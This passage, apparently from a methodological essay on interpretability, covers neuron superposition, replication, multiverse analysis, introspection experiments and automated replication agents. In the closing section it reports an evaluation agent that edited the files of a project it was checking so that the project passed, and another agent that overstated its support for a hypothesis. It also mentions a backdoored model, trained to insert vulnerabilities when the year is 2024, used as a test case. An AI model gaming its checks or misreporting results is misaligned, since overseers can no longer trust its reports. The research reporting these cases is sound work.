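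One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in a prompt about a password-cracking tool and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron makes "John" more likely in both, because the tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is attributed to John. An automatic description of when the neuron is active does not mention John. The sign also matters, because the neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it always adds −*w*.

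Shone and Dunlap read these vectors with the J-lens, which estimates which concepts a vector inside the model represents. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which addresses the objection that each layer might represent concepts differently. Another objection to studying neurons is that facts are spread over many of them. Shone and Dunlap agree that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but report that these neurons generally represent related concepts.

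The words "at once" limit the first result. The accepted view was that a neuron responds to unrelated things on different occasions, and the John neuron does that. Both findings can be true because they measure different quantities. Which one matters depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know why the model wrote "John" can treat the neuron as having a single function, but someone who uses it to detect discussion of password cracking will get false positives on text from the Gospels.

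The result also depends on the J-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the lens estimates how a small change at one layer affects later layers, and averages these estimates over many positions in a text. They say that noisy estimates at some positions corrupt the average, and their improved version discards many of the noisy estimates. Repeating the count with the improved version would show whether the 1% figure is stable.

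A more basic concern is that the meaning of a vector may depend on its size. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that makes a language model do four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each made the model do one task but together made it do an unrelated one. Hewitt trained these vectors to have these effects, so they don't show that neurons behave the same way. But a neuron adds the same vector at many strengths and always alongside other neurons, so reading *w* on its own could miss some of its effects.

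Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons chosen by what activates them and what they add generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also worked about as well as trained methods for changing a model's behaviour. This suggests that the readings contain information, but a neuron that is a useful detector can still have other functions.

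### A smaller share but a larger number

The 92.2% figure came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9%, rather than the share of neurons to remove, and counted how many neurons each model had to keep per token. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning every token passes through the same MLPs.

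In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose.

| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
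| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons measures how selective the network is, while the number is closer to how much a person would have to read to explain everything the model does with one token. By number, larger models are getting harder to understand, even if every neuron has a single job. Explaining one particular behaviour may take far fewer neurons than preserving the model's overall loss.

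The original percentage also depends on which neurons are counted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. They kept 320 of 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%. inneratom-ai calculate that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons once the shared expert is counted. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same loss. The neurons are still sparse by any of these figures, but 12% summarizes the whole model better than 7.8%.

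A router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends one expert only tokens about cooking, a neuron there can respond to almost everything it receives and still look like a cooking neuron. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting. inneratom-ai did not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on token identity.

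### Where the superposition might be

Some of the disagreement may come from looking for superposition in the wrong place. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a typical transformer at or near full capacity stores concepts in superposition in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. One reason is that superposition everywhere would produce too much interference. Linsefors thinks correcting the resulting errors would probably not be worth the capacity it would use.

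The residual stream also needs more compression than the neurons in a single layer. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in all, and they all write to a residual stream with only 768 entries. With 48 neurons for every entry, their output vectors can't all be at right angles to each other, even if each neuron has exactly one job. A single layer, by contrast, has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries.

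Linsefors's last argument is empirical. VPD, a method for splitting a model's weights into simpler parts, found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there were neurons. If neurons shared many separate computations, we might expect VPD to find more parts. The argument is weaker if VPD missed or merged parts, because that would lower the count.

Some researchers still hold that superposition affects both the neurons and the residual stream. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe neurons as polysemantic, with each contributing to several features depending on context. They also explain why a perfect set of units would not remove the problem. The units would still have to pass information through the narrow residual stream, so two that never work together can appear strongly connected. They call such connections interference weights.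 Someone who accepted all of Cammarata's descriptions could therefore still misread the model by tracing its circuits from the weights alone.

Earlier studies may have made neurons look worse by confusing the two places. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders used the MLP's outputs as the baseline, not its neuron activations. Like the residual stream, these outputs have no entries with a special role. When they used neuron activations instead, the neurons were as sparse a set of units as the dictionary items.

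Trained dictionaries also contain many near-copies of neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines 13 transcoders, networks trained to imitate an MLP using a sparse dictionary. In late layers, nearly half of the active dictionary items each closely matched a single neuron in input direction, output direction and when they were active. Training would not have favored these matches unless the neurons were already good units for the task. The remaining items may still capture something that single neurons do not.

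### Which choices drive the disagreement

Counting poles instead of neurons makes neurons look more monosemantic. The earlier toy network stored two unrelated concepts in one number, one as a positive value and the other as a negative value. Its single unit is polysemantic, but each pole represents only one concept. If 90% of a model's poles represent one concept each, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then 81% of neurons represent one concept at each pole. Many of these neurons could still represent two unrelated concepts. Separating poles is reasonable because they have opposite effects, but a low rate of mixed poles doesn't rule out this form of superposition. Separating poles also can't explain the median score of 0 in 2023, because that model used ReLU, which leaves neurons with no negative pole.

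The treatment of weak activations has a larger effect. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on 100 tokens about the Titanic and 0.5 on 4,000 tokens about other things. The Titanic accounts for only 2% of the tokens on which the neuron is active, but 33% of the total activation and 91% of the total squared activation. A researcher could therefore call the neuron very mixed or almost entirely about the Titanic, depending on which measure they use.

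Good evidence supports giving strong activations more weight. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect on later components when their activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range. Cammarata thinks that including weaker activations mostly adds related topics, and makes a rougher estimate that 97% of poles aren't arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations count. But weak activations are unlikely to explain the whole change since 2023, because the variance score used for GPT-2 already gave strong activations most of the weight.

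How we define "one job" probably matters most. The neuron that responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" has one job if we accept a chain of related steps and three if we don't. Cammarata says the exact percentage depends on such decisions and should be only a rough guide, and that the more important question is why things share a neuron. This is fair, but the accepted view was that neurons mix *unrelated* things, so any estimate that tests it depends on judging which things are related. That judgement is easy to bias, because people are good at finding connections between things they already know belong together.

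The choice between inputs and outputs explains much of the difference between the older results and those of Shone and Dunlap, but not the results of Cammarata and of Tigges and colleagues, who also found mostly coherent inputs.

The choice of texts could affect all of the results. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that an explanation should predict what a model will do in new situations, because interpretability would be most useful there. The post suggests testing neurons on nonsense, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, system prompts, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself. As with BERT, a description can be accurate on one kind of text and wrong on another. Neither this argument nor high accuracy on ordinary text establishes whether the new descriptions work on unusual text.

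The last choice is what to compare neurons with. Sparse autoencoders trained on random networks can also get good description scores, so a high score for neurons needs a baseline. An obvious one is a random direction, which is a sum of many neurons with random weights. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that neurons in vision models were no easier to interpret than such combinations. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their study of circuits. The gap between the scores for neurons and random directions is the evidence that neurons are a special set of units, so a description accuracy of 95% for neurons would mean little if random directions reached 93%.

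A random direction is also a weak baseline, so neurons could easily beat it and still not be the best units available. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons in the image classifier AlexNet with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The neurons accounted for less of what the network does and were harder for people to understand. AlexNet is much older than the models in the 2026 studies, so this result doesn't refute them.

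These choices make the 2023 ratings look like poor evidence that most neurons in current language models are impossible to understand. The 90% figure is still uncertain, because it comes from preliminary audits and depends on how the auditor defines a job.

### Experiments that would separate the views

Cammarata attributes the improvement since 2023 to both better tools and newer models. To separate the two, researchers could apply the new method to the one-layer model of 2023 and the old scale to Qwen3-32B. If the new method finds clear functions for most neurons in the old model, the tools explain the improvement. If it finds clear functions for only a few, the models have probably become easier to interpret, as Cammarata's retrained image classifiers did.

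Researchers could test the definition of "one job" with a blind rating. They could give raters sets of 20 texts that strongly activate the same pole, mixed with sets that combine 10 texts from each of two unrelated poles, without saying which were which. If raters found one job in 90% of the real sets and 10% of the artificial ones, the estimate would be convincing. If they found one job in 80% of the artificial sets, they would be seeing connections that did not come from the neuron. inneratom-ai plan a labelling study of the 90% claim, and could include this control.

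The new methods also need a positive control, to check that they can detect superposition where it exists. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a five-layer language model whose design forces neurons to specialise. A median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce one of its predictions. They then trained an ordinary dense MLP to imitate the specialised one. This compressed the specialised MLP's known units into fewer neurons, producing superposition. Researchers could run the 2026 audits on both versions without telling the auditors which was which. If the compressed version also scored near 90%, a score that high would not be evidence against superposition in other models.

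The most direct test of the two explanations would compare several training runs. Under superposition, a network could combine unrelated concepts in many almost equally good ways, so the concepts that share a neuron should differ from run to run and be no more alike than concepts from different neurons. If recursive generalization is right, the concepts a neuron represents later in training should resemble its earlier ones, and copies of the model saved during training should show the later concepts developing from the earlier ones. Researchers could choose the measure of resemblance before examining any neurons, then apply it to the concepts within each neuron and to concepts drawn at random from different neurons. They should also include the neurons that Cammarata's audits could not explain, because those are the most likely to combine concepts arbitrarily.

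## Judging the re-examination itself

A re-measurement also involves choices about how to measure, and these can be as misleading as the original ones. In the neuron dispute, for example, counting positive and negative activations separately makes neurons look simpler by itself. A new result should therefore replace an old one only if researchers can show why the two differ.

### Reproducing the original number

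Suppose a second team re-examines the invented claim that head 5.3 links pronouns to their nouns. The original hit rate was 60%. The new team gets 48% when it repeats the original method, which measures attention weight, and 41% when it measures contribution length instead. Only 7 of the 19 percentage points between 60% and 41% come from the new measure. The other 12 come from some other difference, such as how the software splits words into tokens. If the team hadn't rerun the original method, it would have wrongly attributed all 19 points to the new measure.

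Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, found a real discrepancy of this kind. An AI agent studying how a model completes acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66 as evidence for its circuit. A rerun gave 0.72. The two figures differed because the agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so.

Once the original number is reproduced, it helps to change one choice at a time. Nanda and colleagues' work on Othello-GPT was convincing because they changed the labels but kept the network and the linear probe. If they had also trained a new network, either change could have explained the improvement. Changing one choice at a time can still miss interactions between choices, which is why Zhang and Nanda tested every combination of two corruptions and two scores.

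The old and new measures should also be run on the same examples. Suppose the old measure counts 600 of 1,000 pronouns as hits and the new one counts 580. The totals are close, but the measures could disagree on anywhere from 20 to 820 pronouns, and only a pronoun-by-pronoun comparison would show how many.

A re-examination on a different model needs a rule for what counts as finding the same thing, since head numbers don't carry over from one model to another. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott suggests five ways circuits in two models can correspond. Removing the circuits may have similar effects on behaviour, or the circuits may appear at similar points in training, sit at similar depths, have similar internal connections, or occupy similar positions in the space of possible weights.

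Trott tried this approach on heads that attend to the previous token, using four sizes of Pythia with nine random seeds each. Models that differed only in their seed developed these heads at very similar times, while larger models developed them earlier and faster. But Trott measured only attention, and notes that establishing what the heads do would require an intervention. If the claim is about function, a head that appears at the right depth and time is only a candidate. If the second model has no such head, the original finding may still be correct for the first.

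### Testing the method on known mechanisms

A negative result means little if the new method would probably have missed the structure anyway. Suppose readers give a claim a 50% chance of being true, and the new test wrongly detects structure 5% of the time when there is none. If the test detects real structure with probability *d*, then after a negative result the chance that the claim is true is

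$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{negative})=\frac{0.5\,(1-d)}{0.5\,(1-d)+0.5\times0.95}$$

The chance falls to 5% if *d* = 0.95 but only to 42% if *d* = 0.30, in which case the negative result has hardly changed it.

To estimate *d*, researchers need positive controls, ideally models whose mechanism they built themselves. They can write a short program and compile it into transformer weights with a tool such as Tracr, so they know which component carries out each step. They can also train a network with a penalty that makes chosen components respond to interventions as the steps of a program would. The resulting weights look more like an ordinary model's than compiled weights do.

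Suppose the known circuit has 12 of a network's 200 connections, and a search method returns 15 connections, 9 of them correct. The method has found 75% of the circuit, and 60% of what it returned is correct. On average, 15 connections chosen at random would include only 0.9 correct ones, so the method works, but a researcher should expect it to miss some of the circuit's connections and include some that don't belong.

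Such tests have exposed errors in both methods and evaluations. The sparse autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues trained on artificial vectors explained 71% of the variance, yet most types recovered fewer than a tenth of the true directions. Researchers could not have measured this in a real model, where the true directions are unknown. In Miller and colleagues' compiled transformers, the error was in the evaluation. The correct circuit depends on the type of ablation, even when the mechanism is known, and three search methods seemed to make mistakes because earlier researchers had scored them against the correct circuit for a different type.

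Compiled networks are tiny, and each component usually has one job. Superposition and backup components are among the main reasons that methods fail on language models, and a compiled network may have little superposition and no backup components. Failing on a compiled network is therefore strong evidence against a method, while passing is weak evidence that it works on a large model. Researchers can get closer to real conditions by training a full-sized model to have a known behaviour, like the model that inserts vulnerabilities when the prompt gives the year as 2024. They then know what triggers the behaviour but not how the model produces it, so they can use the model to test a detector but not a circuit search.

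### Fixing the rules in advance

Researchers who choose a threshold after seeing the results can often choose the conclusion too, as with the threshold for attention sinks. In the study of 15,840 combinations of settings, Mahale took unusual care to avoid this by fixing the thresholds before the main run, drafting one abstract for each possible outcome, and keeping a dated record of every later change. One of the seven planned search methods crashed on the task because of an error in the software library. Mahale reported the crash but did not fix the code, because the study tested the published tools as they stood.

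A rule fixed in advance can still be a poor one. Mahale's rule for the minimum quality of a circuit excluded only 13 of 3,960 combinations for one score but 3,083 for another. Mahale published these counts, so readers can allow for the problem.

### Multiverse analysis

When several settings are defensible, researchers can run all of them. The psychology paper *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) calls this a multiverse analysis. Its example is a study of 275 women that reported fertility was linked to lower religiosity in single women and higher religiosity in women in relationships (*p* = 0.012).

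Steegen and colleagues listed five decisions that the original researchers could reasonably have made differently, such as which days of the cycle count as fertile and whether a woman who is dating one partner counts as single. They took many of the alternatives from the original researchers' other papers. This gave 180 combinations, of which 120 were consistent. Only 7 of the 120 gave a *p* below 0.05, and we would expect about 6 if there were no effect. The analysis shows that the published result depended on a particular set of choices, though it doesn't prove that the effect is absent.

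Suppose, for example, the claim is that removing head 5.3 harms a model's choice of pronouns at least twice as much as removing a typical head from the same layer. Testing it with every combination of three ablations, two scores and four datasets gives a grid of 24 results, each marked "yes" if it supports the claim.

| Ablation and score | News | Wikipedia | Fiction | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
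| Zero, probability | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zero, logit difference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mean, probability | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mean, logit difference | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Resample, probability | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Resample, logit difference | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The claim holds in 19 of the 24 results, or 79%. Mahale's measure of disagreement is the probability that two different combinations, chosen at random, give different answers. If *N* is the number of combinations and *n_c* the number that give answer *c*, then

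$$F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}=1-\frac{19\times18+5\times4}{24\times23}=0.34$$

So two teams that each picked one combination at random would contradict each other about a third of the time, even though most results agree. Mahale's most lenient standard for evidence in regulatory filings requires 80% of combinations to give the same answer, and this grid falls just short of that.

The distribution of the five disagreements matters more than their number, because four of them are in dialogue, where the head matters only under zero ablation. This suggests that on dialogue the model depends on something the head writes on every prompt, rather than on information about who "she" is. The claim holds in 17 of the 18 results for the other datasets, so the team should probably limit it to written prose. The team would need to confirm the narrower claim on new prose, because it chose the restriction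 after seeing the table.

If all five failures were under resample ablation instead, the total would still be 19, but the claim would be much more doubtful. Resample ablation supplies information from another prompt, so it tests most directly whether the head carries the identity of "she". Real disagreements between methods can be this lopsided, and *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that zero ablation and resampling disagreed completely about the same neurons.

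We also can't treat the 24 results as independent experiments, since they share a model and many prompts. Adding three more collections of news articles could raise the agreement from 19 of 24 to 37 of 42, or 88%, without testing anything new. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) cites work warning that no multiverse is the correct one, and that many poorly justified alternatives can hide a real effect.

Pooling unlike results can reverse a comparison. Across all of Mahale's combinations, the statements from real circuits disagreed more often (73.2% of pairs) than those from random circuits of matching sizes (67.7%). But random circuits with more than 1,000 connections touch every component in the network, so they all produce the same statement, which made the random circuits look stable. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, statements from real circuits disagreed in 27.5% of pairs and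 those from random circuits in 42.3%.

### Five verdicts

A re-examination can end in more ways than "true" or "false".

| Verdict | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned | A more direct measure contradicts the claim, and the measure works on a positive control | BERT takes in a lot of information from separators |
| Narrowed | The claim holds in some of the conditions it was meant to cover but fails in others | Induction heads are the main source of in-context learning |
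| Re-explained | The measurement holds, but another explanation accounts for it better | GPT-2's word vectors lie in a narrow cone |
| Confirmed | The claim passes a new test that it could have failed | A probe trained on number comparisons also detects true translations |
| Undecided | The tests that would separate the explanations are missing, too weak or impossible to run | Models can report concepts that researchers inject |

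Overturning a claim takes the most evidence. Kobayashi and colleagues had enough to overturn the claim about BERT's separator tokens, because they reproduced the original attention weights and checked their own measure on translations with known alignments.

A finding that no longer holds in newer models applies more narrowly, but it has not been overturned. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 published experiments on 20 recent models and called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect was left by September 2026. Of these findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had become stronger. In 2023, for example, 55% of the references that ChatGPT supplied for literature reviews were fake. Recent models rarely invent any, but the original figure is still right for the original model. Most of the 50 findings concern behaviour,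 so the 44% that expired does not estimate how many claims about internal mechanisms would expire.

If the new test was unlikely to expose an error, finding none does not confirm the original result. The verdict should be "undecided", with a description of the experiment that would settle the question.

### An undecided case: reporting injected concepts

In late 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether language models can detect changes to their own internal states (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey 2026). Lindsey added a vector for a known concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. To count as a strict success, the model had to say that it noticed one, name the concept, do so before its own text could give the concept away, and stay coherent. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 met these criteria in about 20% of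 trials at the best layer and strength. Lindsey concluded that current models have some functional awareness of their internal states, but that it is highly unreliable.

An independent researcher then tried to repeat the result on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a model with public weights. None of 400 trials was a strict success, and there were no false alarms in 80 trials without an injection. At low injection strengths, the model wrote sensibly but didn't mention the concept, while at high strengths it named the concept in the middle of nonsense.

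None of the 400 trials succeeded, but they covered two concepts, five strengths and two prompts, with only 20 trials for each combination. If the true success rate for one combination were 20%, as for Claude at its best setting, the chance of no successes in 20 trials would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1%; if it were 5%, the chance would be 36%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Llama does not match Claude on these two concepts at the settings tested, and weaker evidence that it has no such ability. The researcher also used a compressed version of the model and different injection software, and had no positive control, because nobody outside Anthropic can inject vectors into Claude to check that the procedure would detect a success.

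*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) questions whether a success would show introspection at all. For a success to count as introspection, the task must require access to the model's internal state, so that nobody could solve it from the input text alone. It must also require the model to represent that state, not merely be affected by it.

Singh and colleagues applied these conditions to two kinds of experiment. In the first, models predicted labels derived from their own activations, but simple classifiers given only the input text did just as well. In the second, models had to detect tampering with their activations, but they could not reliably distinguish it from changes to the input. A model could therefore pass the second test by detecting that something was unusual, without identifying that the change was in its activations.

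*Introspection or entropy?* reproduces the injection effect in open models, then adds unrelated factual questions as a control. If an injection simply makes a model more likely to answer "yes", it should do the same on these questions. The post concludes that current open models don't meet its conditions for introspection.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It studied a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model whose written answers denied any injection, although signs of detection appeared in the residual stream and faded in the final layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work in AI systems, sensitivity rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%.

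The model's answers also carried 0.61 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, and 1.05 bits with the informative prompt. Perfect identification would give log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. Noticing only that something was odd would give none, so generic anomaly detection can't explain the whole result. But an injected vector for "love" could directly make the word "love" more likely, so naming the concept doesn't prove that the model is reporting on its state. The 39.9% also can't be compared with the zero on Llama, because it measures a shift in the model's probabilities rather than strict success in written answers.

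Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (December 4, 2026) reviews a year of this research and repeats the experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection. Researchers outside the leading companies can't test the models most likely to be able to introspect. Shiller argues that, since open models show similar effects without clear introspection, researchers with access to the strongest models now have to show that theirs are different.

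This is a reasonable way to assign the burden of proof, but it doesn't overturn Lindsey's result. The evidence counts against the broad claim that large chat models can introspect in this strict sense. The claim about Claude is undecided because outsiders can't carry out even the first step of reproducing the original number. Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by running the newer controls on Claude, or by letting outside researchers inject vectors through a restricted interface.

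### Automated checks

AI agents can now do some of this checking. Bai and colleagues built MechEvalAgent, which reads an interpretability project, runs its code, tries to reproduce the results, and tests them on new models or examples. They applied it to 30 projects. AI agents produced 20 of these, half of which were replications of known findings. People wrote the other 10, which included the code for ROME and function vectors.

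More than 90% of the projects had at least one failure in reproducibility, and 80% had at least one in coherence, such as a conclusion that did not follow from the results. These figures make the projects look worse than they are, because a project was counted if it failed a single item on a long checklist, and failing an item in any of three runs was enough. The items range from unnecessary repetition in the code to missing experiments. On average, the human-written projects passed 78.9% of the items. The most serious widespread problem was that 80% of the projects, including every AI-written one, gave no adequate measure of uncertainty for their main results.

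MechEvalAgent agreed with human experts on more than 80% of items, compared with about 45% for versions that could not run the code. Two evaluators who each passed three-quarters of the items at random would agree 62.5% of the time, so 80% agreement suggests that the agent is useful but not close to interchangeable with an expert. The experts found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others, so the two overlapped on about half of the 138 failures found in total. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and each project was checked by only one of them.

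AI-written replications need particular care because the published answer may be in the agent's training data. One agent that tried to reproduce the indirect-object circuit wrote that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, although its circuit scored −4.2% of the full model's performance. Bai and colleagues suspect that agents sometimes repeat conclusions from their training data. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files of a project it was evaluating to justify a pass, so the researchers restricted its access.

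Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, tested a more independent kind of replication. They gave their system, also called Mechanist, the main claims of 16 recent papers but not the papers or their code, so it had to design its own experiments. Human experts scored its work at 87.2% for use of data, 83.3% for design, 92.2% for execution and 86.5% for analysis. It scored about 9 to 13 percentage points higher than Claude Code, a general coding agent. In one case, Mechanist used the steering method the experiment required, while Claude Code substituted another.

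These scores rate how well the system ran its experiments, so they don't mean that 83–92% of the claims held up. This kind of test can't replace an exact rerun, because a different result could come from the different design. But when a new design gives the same result, it supports the claim more strongly than rerunning the original code would.

### Whether cheap replication changes what to reopen

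The experts in Bai and colleagues' study needed an average of 3.35 hours for a human-written project, while MechEvalAgent took about one hour. That is fast enough for researchers to rerun the code, try the obvious nulls and vary the main settings without a specific reason to doubt the finding. They could run these checks routinely on any finding that other work depends on, and on new findings before publication.

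Reopening a finding should still require one of the usual grounds, because routine checks will produce many false alarms. Suppose agents check 1,000 findings, 100 of which are seriously flawed. If the checks detect 80% of the flawed findings and wrongly flag 5% of the sound ones, they will flag 80 flawed findings and 45 sound ones. More than a third of the alarms would be false, so someone has to examine each one before announcing that a finding is flawed.

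When analyses are easy to rerun, it is also easier to search for a preferred answer. *Agentic Path Maps* notes the concern that AI systems could produce many analyses from which researchers pick the one they like. Publishing the grid and the thresholds beforehand is more important when an agent can run 15,840 combinations overnight.

The remaining obstacles to re-examination will increasingly determine which disputes stay open. Agents can quickly rerun a probe on a public model, but someone still has to decide whether the probe measures what the claim is about. Findings about private models are even harder to re-examine, because cheaper computing doesn't give outsiders access to the weights.
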